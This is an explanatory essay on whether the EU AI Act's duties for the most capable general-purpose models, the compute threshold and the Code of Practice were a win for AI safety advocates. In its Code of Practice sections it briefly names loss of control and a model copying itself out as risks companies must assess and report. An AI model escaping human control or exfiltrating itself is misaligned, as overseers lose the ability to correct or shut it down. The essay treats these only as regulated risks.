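# Whether the EU AI Act was a win for AI safety advocates

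## What the Act requires of the most capable AI models

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers of the most capable of these models have extra duties. AI safety advocates, people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, had asked for such duties. France, Germany and Italy tried to remove them from the draft in late 2023, but the duties stayed in.

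A "win" can mean that the advocates got the text they wanted, that the text changed what AI companies do, or that the chance of a catastrophe went down. A win on the text is the easiest to establish, since anyone can compare the law with what the advocates asked for. A change in conduct is harder to show, because a company that runs a test, delays a release or reports an accident might have done so without a law. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe directly, so any judgement about it depends on an argument about which conduct matters. A company could also comply fully with a text that the advocates liked and still spend its effort on the wrong danger.

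### From uses to models

The Act began as a law about uses of AI. The law firm VdA's guide describes four classes of AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act heavily regulates programs that screen job applicants and barely regulates spam filters, even if both use the same technique. This approach is hard to apply to a model that has no particular use. The developer of a large language model does not know whether a customer will use it to build a tutor or a hiring tool, and some dangers, such as help with making a weapon, come from the model's capabilities rather than the product built on it. During the negotiations, legislators therefore added two tiers of separate rules for general-purpose models.

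The lower tier covers every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. Providers in this tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they belong to the upper tier.

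The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. Its foundation is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page reproduces it; the institute is itself one of the advocacy groups concerned with catastrophic harm. The definition has three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
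- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public security, fundamental rights, health, safety or society at large.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on one another's products.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 falls behind as better ones appear, although it can do as much harm as before. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that large-scale manipulation or discrimination can just as well come from models behind the frontier.

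### Two routes into the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the classification rule as it has stood since July 2026. A model belongs to the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

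Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. In Prighter's copy of the annex, these include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used and the kinds of input and output. A European Commission question-and-answer page also mentions tested capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Designation is the safeguard for cases where a model reaches frontier performance with little computation.

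For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb gives the training computation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Its developer would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

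Meta has models close to both cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Llama-3 70B just under the threshold. Epoch has identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it believes are below it but cannot rule out. The list ends around the middle of 2025, so the number today must be higher. The figures are also rough, since many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. In those cases Epoch infers it from a model's test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side.

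The law therefore makes the company, which knows the figure, responsible for reporting. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can come before training ends. The provider may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The extra duties no longer apply if the Commission accepts this argument. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

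The Act defines the most capable models relative to the state of the art, but its compute threshold is fixed, so the two diverge as training compute grows. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The version in force since July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP.

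The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU. The same text excludes research, testing and development before then, except testing in real-world conditions. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model that a company uses only internally also counts as placed on the market if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

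### The four duties

Article 55 contains the extra obligations, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives in full. A provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
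- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack to an adequate level.

This list of requirements is short for a law meant to govern catastrophic risk. The Act does not set a maximum level of risk for a model, and a company does not need a licence to release one. What the Act requires in practice depends largely on who defines words such as "adequate" and "mitigate".

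### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in the details of these requirements. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic-risk models. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The safety chapter took nine months to write, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts. According to the opening statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it was written for about 5 to 15 providers, but the 10^25 threshold might soon cover many more.

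Providers must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55 lets a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard (a formal technical standard) replaces it. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 attaches that presumption only to harmonised standards. The Commission can still find that a provider relying on the Code has not complied.

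The safety chapter describes a repeating process that starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how the company will assess and reduce systemic risk across all its models. The framework must state the company's criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards it would need at each risk level. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have already reached. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

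For each model, the company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, which the chapter describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as automating the discovery and use of software flaws in large-scale attacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

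The company must also look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, but it decides for itself which of these its model poses. The short list matters most to someone worried about catastrophe, because a company must include loss of control in its assessment even if it finds the idea far-fetched. Critics dispute the choice of risks on the short list.

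The company then analyzes each risk by writing scenarios of how it could turn into harm, testing the model's abilities and tendencies, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a grade such as "moderate". After release, the company keeps monitoring the model. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

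Then the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. On paper this is a duty to stop, which Article 55 itself does not state explicitly.

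However, the company sets its own risk tolerance. CSET sees some protection in requiring it to do so beforehand, since it then cannot adjust its tolerance to suit a release. That protection is only partial, because the company may update its framework later. The chapter requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework was updated, so the regulator will have a record of any change to the tolerance.

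The company puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must send to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. It has to explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and name the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any reports by outside evaluators. For its most capable models, the company generally sends an update every six months. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late and provide an interim version in the meantime. The chapter contains no step at which the AI Office approves a release. Companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET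 criticised.

Two other parts of the chapter give numbers to vague duties in the Act. On cybersecurity, the defences must at least withstand outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also cover insider threats, which the chapter takes to include a model that copies itself out. States, with far larger budgets, are not part of that minimum. On incidents, the chapter sets deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

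| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it. TechInformed reported Meta's complaint that the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path", and noted that no Chinese company had signed either.

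For catastrophic risk, xAI's partial signature is nearly as good as a full one, because xAI accepted the chapter that covers it. Meta and the Chinese developers have not committed to that chapter's tiers, deadlines or duty to stop, though Article 55 still binds them if they place systemic-risk models on the EU market. When it invited companies to sign, the European Commission (2025) promised signatories less paperwork, more predictability and enforcement focused on whether they keep to the Code.

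### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and the Commission said that during that first year it would treat signatories who had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

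The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, left these dates unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models, which were added late to the Act, are therefore enforceable more than a year before the high-risk rules that were central to its original design. The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

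The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists further powers. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Before the Commission requests any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any safeguards the provider offers there binding.

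In practice, the AI Office is likely to start informally. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises companies on the Act, reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

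The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act, withholding information, giving misleading answers, ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, but the Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount. Before it decides, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

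## The 2023 fight over foundation models and the case for a win

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, contained none of these duties and had no rules for models without a fixed use. Researchers who study the long-term effects of AI noticed the gap within months. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), from Cambridge and Valencia, described a company that adapts a general language model for medical or legal decisions. The draft did not make clear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements. The researchers urged the Commission to deal with such cases before general-purpose systems dominated the market.

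The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) dates from the same month, August. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) recalls the institute's warning that the proposal had no way to deal with general-purpose AI. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and research and helped shape the provisions he writes about, so he has a stake in how people judge them.

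An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the national governments under a presidency that rotates every six months. The Council acted first. Uuk credits the Slovenian presidency with raising the issue in November 2021, but the article it added mostly kept general-purpose AI out of the law. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, by the lawyers Kohn and van Neerven (2023), explains that duties would arise only when someone sold or used a general system for a purpose the Act already covered. In 2022 the French presidency proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency then proposed requiring these systems to meet all the high-risk requirements. The governments agreed on a common position late that year, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text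 left a large loophole, because a provider could usually avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions.

The Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version introduced the term "foundation model" and imposed duties on the developers of all such models, whatever their use. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then tried to reconcile the texts in closed meetings called trilogues. On 24 October they came close to a two-tier compromise that would apply the strictest duties only to the most powerful models. On 5 November the Spanish presidency circulated a draft that required developers in the upper tier to assess systemic risks, accept audits and register their models in a public database. One open dispute was who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act coming into force, while the Parliament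 wanted the definition in the law itself.

### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

The compromise collapsed on 9 November in a technical committee of the Council, where Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven write that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments were one state short of being able to block the Act. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have nearly half of it.

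Italy, France and Germany set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which they circulated on 18 November. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology, so a risk-based law should regulate applications. They objected to "un-tested norms" for foundation models and to administrative burdens that would hinder innovation in Europe. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of legal duties, and they rejected the two tiers outright.

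Under this plan each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security testing. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another for breaking the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct this, the EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment. Only the card was mandatory, so the plan did not require developers to act on a bad test result.

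France and Germany both had companies to protect. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes how close these companies were to their governments. Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Macron, part-owned and advised Mistral AI. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter from more than 150 executives against the Parliament's text, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. In Germany, Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the developer Aleph Alpha, argued against any regulation of "foundational technology" on a panel with the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Habeck warned that very large companies could cope with the rules but smaller ones like Aleph Alpha might not.

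Habeck's argument was stronger against the Parliament's June text, which covered every foundation model, than against the tiers. Kohn and van Neerven point out that the strict tier would have applied mostly to companies from outside Europe. Opposing it to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha makes sense mainly if those companies expected to reach that tier. Small companies also stood to lose from self-regulation, according to Jascha Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), because it would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that build on their models.

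Google also opposed the tiers, arguing in a paper called *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that training compute is a poor indicator of risk. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute, and two models trained with the same compute may differ in how carefully their data was checked and their safety tested. Google preferred to classify models by their performance in tests, as cars are rated by crash tests, and to leave the details to voluntary codes. The objection to compute has merit, and the Act partly meets it by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. But Google conceded that the tests it preferred were not yet well established. Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when no such test is possible.

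Supporters of binding rules responded publicly. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and the AI critic Gary Marcus also voiced concern. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued with Cédric O online and said that former officeholders should not engage in politics on their old portfolio, according to *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023). The Parliament's refusal to give way mattered more for the outcome. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, said the Parliament could not accept the proposal, and the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak had already called the Council's direction "an absolute no go".

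The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept an upper tier for models with systemic risk, which it would at first measure by computing power. To satisfy the three governments, it relied on non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. The deal of 8 December kept this structure and vocabulary but made the duties binding and enforceable by fines.

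### Hopes and outcome

The first four rows of the table list AI safety advocates' four main hopes going into the last weeks of negotiation. The other rows come from the Future of Life Institute's longer list of demands, which Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out in *FLI Position Paper* that July.

| What advocates wanted | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Rules for all sufficiently capable models | Yes, whatever the model's use |
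| A stricter tier set by compute | Yes, from 10^25 FLOP |
| No open-source exemption from the safety duties | Yes, for models in the upper tier |
| An AI Office free to require evaluations and security | Mostly: the Act requires both, but the detail is in a voluntary Code |
| An independent EU agency | No: the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Certification by outside auditors before release | No: companies assess their own models |
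| A duty on developers to check who their customers are and how they use the model | No |
| Information on planned releases | Partly: providers must report models that reach, or will reach, the threshold |

The compute threshold was stricter than advocates had reason to expect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold. Early press accounts of the deal described broad exemptions for open-source models, and advocates could not tell whether these covered the safety duties. The final text did not exempt open-source models from those duties.

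Brakel and Uuk lost on independent checks. They had written that trusting companies "to self-police" would not protect the public, and they wanted accredited auditors to approve each model before its release. The Act gives the Commission strong powers to investigate a model, but the company still decides whether to release it. For someone who distrusts the companies' judgement, this is a serious loss that the four successes in the table do not make up for.

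Advocates nevertheless backed the result. The Future Society urged governments and the Parliament to approve the text in *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), praising its testing and security duties for models with systemic risk and warning that a new law would take at least two more years. The group was trying to win a vote, so it may have left out complaints, but the endorsement shows that it preferred this text to starting again.

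### Why it may count as a win

The most direct argument for a win is that binding duties survived. Three of the EU's largest states had asked for a single tier with no sanctions at first, but the final law has two tiers and fines. It passed even though companies and their allies in government had fully mobilised against such duties, which suggests that similar rules could pass in other democracies. Much of the practical detail did go into a code, as the three governments had wanted, but that code is backed by law.

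Another argument for a win is that Europe is a large market, with about 17% of the world economy in dollar terms. A company can offer different versions of a chatbot in Europe and elsewhere, but it is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe because training costs so much. Rules on how models are developed could therefore protect people everywhere. This argument is strongest for security, since protecting a model against theft protects it for all customers. Test results are also useful wherever the company sells the model. The argument is weaker for safeguards added after training, which a company can switch off outside Europe. Europe's leverage is also limited, because a company that finds the rules too costly can delay its European release, leave the market or go to court.

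Other governments might also copy the rules, though at the end of 2023 there was little sign of this in the two countries that mattered most for frontier AI. The British minister for AI had said in November that the UK would not regulate in the short term, and the United States was relying on an executive order. The Act could also influence other countries without new laws there. Many countries' medicines regulators rely on the judgement of the US Food and Drug Administration, and authorities abroad could likewise defer to the AI Office if it found that a company had tested or secured a model badly. But they would first have to learn of the finding, and the detailed reports that companies send to the Office are mostly not public.

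The Code of Practice strengthens the case, since its signatories must all assess a common list of risks that includes loss of control. Siméon Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, considers this list one of the Code's biggest changes. He founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks and advises companies and governments. Before the Code, he said, companies had been "cherry picking" risks, and to his knowledge none except perhaps Google DeepMind covered all the usual ones. He also expects progress on estimating how likely harms are. He said some companies probably make these estimates internally but do not publish them because the figures would look bad.

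Campos gave some evidence that a code backed by law works differently from a promise. Company representatives had told him that the code ranked far above voluntary pledges such as their commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. By contrast, under a 2023 White House pledge, companies set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities, but he recalled that someone later tested them and found that almost none of the companies fixed the problems. This evidence comes from one well-connected person's conversations and recollections, at a time when the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, but it fits the argument that companies neglect safety mostly because other work comes first.

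He was less hopeful about the worst companies. He thought they would do the minimum and that the EU alone would struggle to force them into good practice, so he expected the Code to improve the best practices in the field more than the worst. He also called the loss of mandatory whistleblower protection one of the Code's biggest failures. It was in the first three drafts but not the fourth, and he guessed that a large company had pushed for its removal.

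Finally, the Act created new institutions. Uuk reports that the AI Office has more than 125 employees and should grow to at least 140. That number includes lawyers and economists, and only part of the staff works in the AI Safety unit, which studies the systemic risks of the most capable models. The Scientific Panel adds outside experts, who must not have ties to AI providers. Uuk considers these bodies a main achievement because they can update what the law demands without new legislation, but he writes that their value depends on the political will to enforce difficult decisions.

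### Who deserves the credit

Even if the law was a win for advocates, they may not have brought it about. Their best evidence that they did is that general-purpose AI was on the agenda before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain how it got there. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, opened with general-purpose systems, and the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) followed in May. Three Council presidencies had also worked on the issue by November.

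The Council's early texts treated general-purpose AI as a possible component of high-risk products, and the Parliament adopted separate duties for foundation models only after ChatGPT had made them a public concern. Uuk himself writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". Safety advocates were also not the only ones pressing for rules. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a call for regulation with more than 50 signatories. It cited harms that have little to do with catastrophe, such as privacy violations in the collection of training data.

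The upper tier matters most for catastrophic risk and is the hardest part to trace to the advocates. In July 2023 Brakel and Uuk wanted the same duties for all general-purpose systems, and they supported the Council's approach because it did not divide these systems into classes. They feared that a division would lead developers to shut small European companies out of their models. They did ask for assessments to consider "systemic risks to society as a whole", which is close to the wording that became law. But TIME's source in the Parliament credited the Commission with proposing the two tiers, and the Commission's text of 19 November already measured systemic risk by compute.

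The Spanish presidency turned the tiers into a draft, and the Parliament's resistance best explains why the duties ended up binding. The European elections of June 2024 also helped, because a failed negotiation so close to them could have ended the whole Act. The letters and public arguments of November supported the Parliament's negotiators, but it is hard to tell whether this advocacy changed any government's position. Private lobbying is poorly documented, so the advocates may have done more than the documents show. On the public record, they deserve a good deal of credit for raising the problem early and less for the form of the solution.

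### Whether the rules lasted

The EU reopened the Act only two years after adopting it. The Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment delayed the high-risk rules by a year or more. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic-risk models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

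The amendment strengthened the AI Office in one respect. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists clearer powers for remote and on-site inspections and a right to recover the Office's costs when it establishes a breach. These powers are part of the Office's new role supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models, so they add little to the duties on the models themselves. But they do let the Office inspect the products through which most people use those models.

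The model rules probably survived partly because they did not depend on the missing technical standards that served as a reason to delay the high-risk rules. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and points companies to the Code instead. The three governments had favoured codes as an alternative to binding law, but in 2026 the Code helped keep the binding law on schedule because companies could not say they had no guidance on how to comply.

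Rights groups were much more critical of the amendment. In Amnesty International's *EU* statement, Amnesty and eight other organisations called on lawmakers to reject it, saying that it weakened the Act and normalised reopening hard-won protections. Their concern was fundamental rights, where the delays to the high-risk rules matter most, but their point about precedent also applies to the duties on systemic-risk models. The first revision left those duties unchanged, but a future majority could use the same procedure to change them.

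## The case that the rules are symbolic, wrongly aimed or a mistake

The duties on systemic-risk models survived the negotiations of 2023 and the amendment of 2026, but many critics doubt they were worth keeping. Some think the duties are too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Rights groups think they address the wrong harms, and economic critics think Europe adopted them too hastily and held back innovation.

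### An appearance of safety

Critics call the Act symbolic because it leaves so much to the companies. A company needs no licence to train or release a model, judges the model's risk against its own standard, and may decline to sign the Code of Practice. A company with a lax standard could therefore complete every required step, send the AI Office a thorough report and still release a dangerous model. Such a law might also do harm if it persuaded politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

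Safety advocates who criticise the rules in print have tended to ask for more enforcement rather than dismiss the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on catastrophic risk. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. But their first request is full enforcement of the Act and the Code, which would make little sense if they thought the rules were only symbolic.

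The duties in Article 55 bind companies even if they do not sign the Code, so the objection that the Code is voluntary is the easiest to answer. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, on the news site The Next Web).

Self-assessment is a harder problem. Campos, whose organisation advises companies and governments on safety frameworks, points out that the Code's narrower measures all serve a general commitment to keep risk at an acceptable level. A company that follows the wording of a testing rule but misses the danger may therefore still break the general commitment. This helps prevent box-ticking but does less to prevent lax standards, because the company defines "acceptable". The AI Office can challenge the definition, but only if its staff understand the model well enough to argue with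 the people who built it.

In December 2023, some people judged the whole law by how it treated open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which releases such models, celebrated early reports of a broad exemption for them. In an online discussion among people concerned with catastrophic risk, one commenter wrote that the exemption could make the law "net bad", because the law would add bureaucracy and give only the appearance of safety. The concern was reasonable, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved.

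The final text addressed that fear by denying the open-source exemption to systemic-risk models. But some duties are much less effective once a model is freely available, because the developer cannot recall the copies and can hardly monitor how people use them. The effect of the rules on open models therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment before release and on whether the model counts as systemic-risk.

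### The compute threshold

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a proxy for the danger it poses. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, shows how the two can diverge. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Training it took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and one version is free to download.

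Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judged that the model could make four of the steps easier, but they call these judgements subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

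Their legal analysis identifies a gap that a lower threshold would not close. Only a general-purpose model can belong to the upper tier, and under the Commission's guidelines such a model would normally generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the rules. However, Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could still take a broader view. For now, the Act's safety duties appear to cover large chatbots that can discuss proteins but not models that design them.

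The threshold also loses its grip as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that continues, the training compute needed to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP is, after *t* years:

FLOP needed ≈ 10^25 / 6^*t*

After two years this gives 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. After just over two and a half years it falls to 10^23 FLOP, the level below which the Commission does not normally treat a model as general-purpose. Under the Act's relative definition this is not necessarily a flaw, because by then the model is far behind the frontier. But if a model could help someone make a weapon, a later model with the same capabilities, trained with less compute, could do so too.

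In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models could still be well above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This supports the EU's choice of a lower threshold, since the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order would have missed most of them.

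Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If so, outsiders cannot reliably tell which models are above the threshold, and the regulator depends on the companies' own figures. Measures other than compute have problems too. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using this measure as a limit, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

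The threshold may also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas the Code's drafters had about 5 to 15 providers in mind. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would spare companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023.

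Defenders of the threshold reply that it was meant only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to detect models that deserve scrutiny, then evaluations to decide what precautions they need. The Act largely follows this approach. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, calls for adjusting the threshold for algorithmic improvements and supplementing it with benchmarks (*CHAPTER V*, a copy of the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman). The Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), has published six reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds.

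Designation is the Act's main remedy for dangerous models below the compute threshold. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so the Commission could designate a capable agent trained with relatively little compute. A designated provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no designation or list appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission may have had no suitable case or may have dealt with companies informally. Until it uses the power, designation remains a largely theoretical answer to the objections about compute.

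### The Code's list of risks

Rights groups object mainly to which risks the rules target, and less to how strict the rules are. Their dispute with the Code's drafters peaked in March 2025 over the third draft. That draft made assessment compulsory for the same four risks as the final Code, including loss of control, but it moved risks to fundamental rights to a separate list "for potential consideration", which made assessing them optional.

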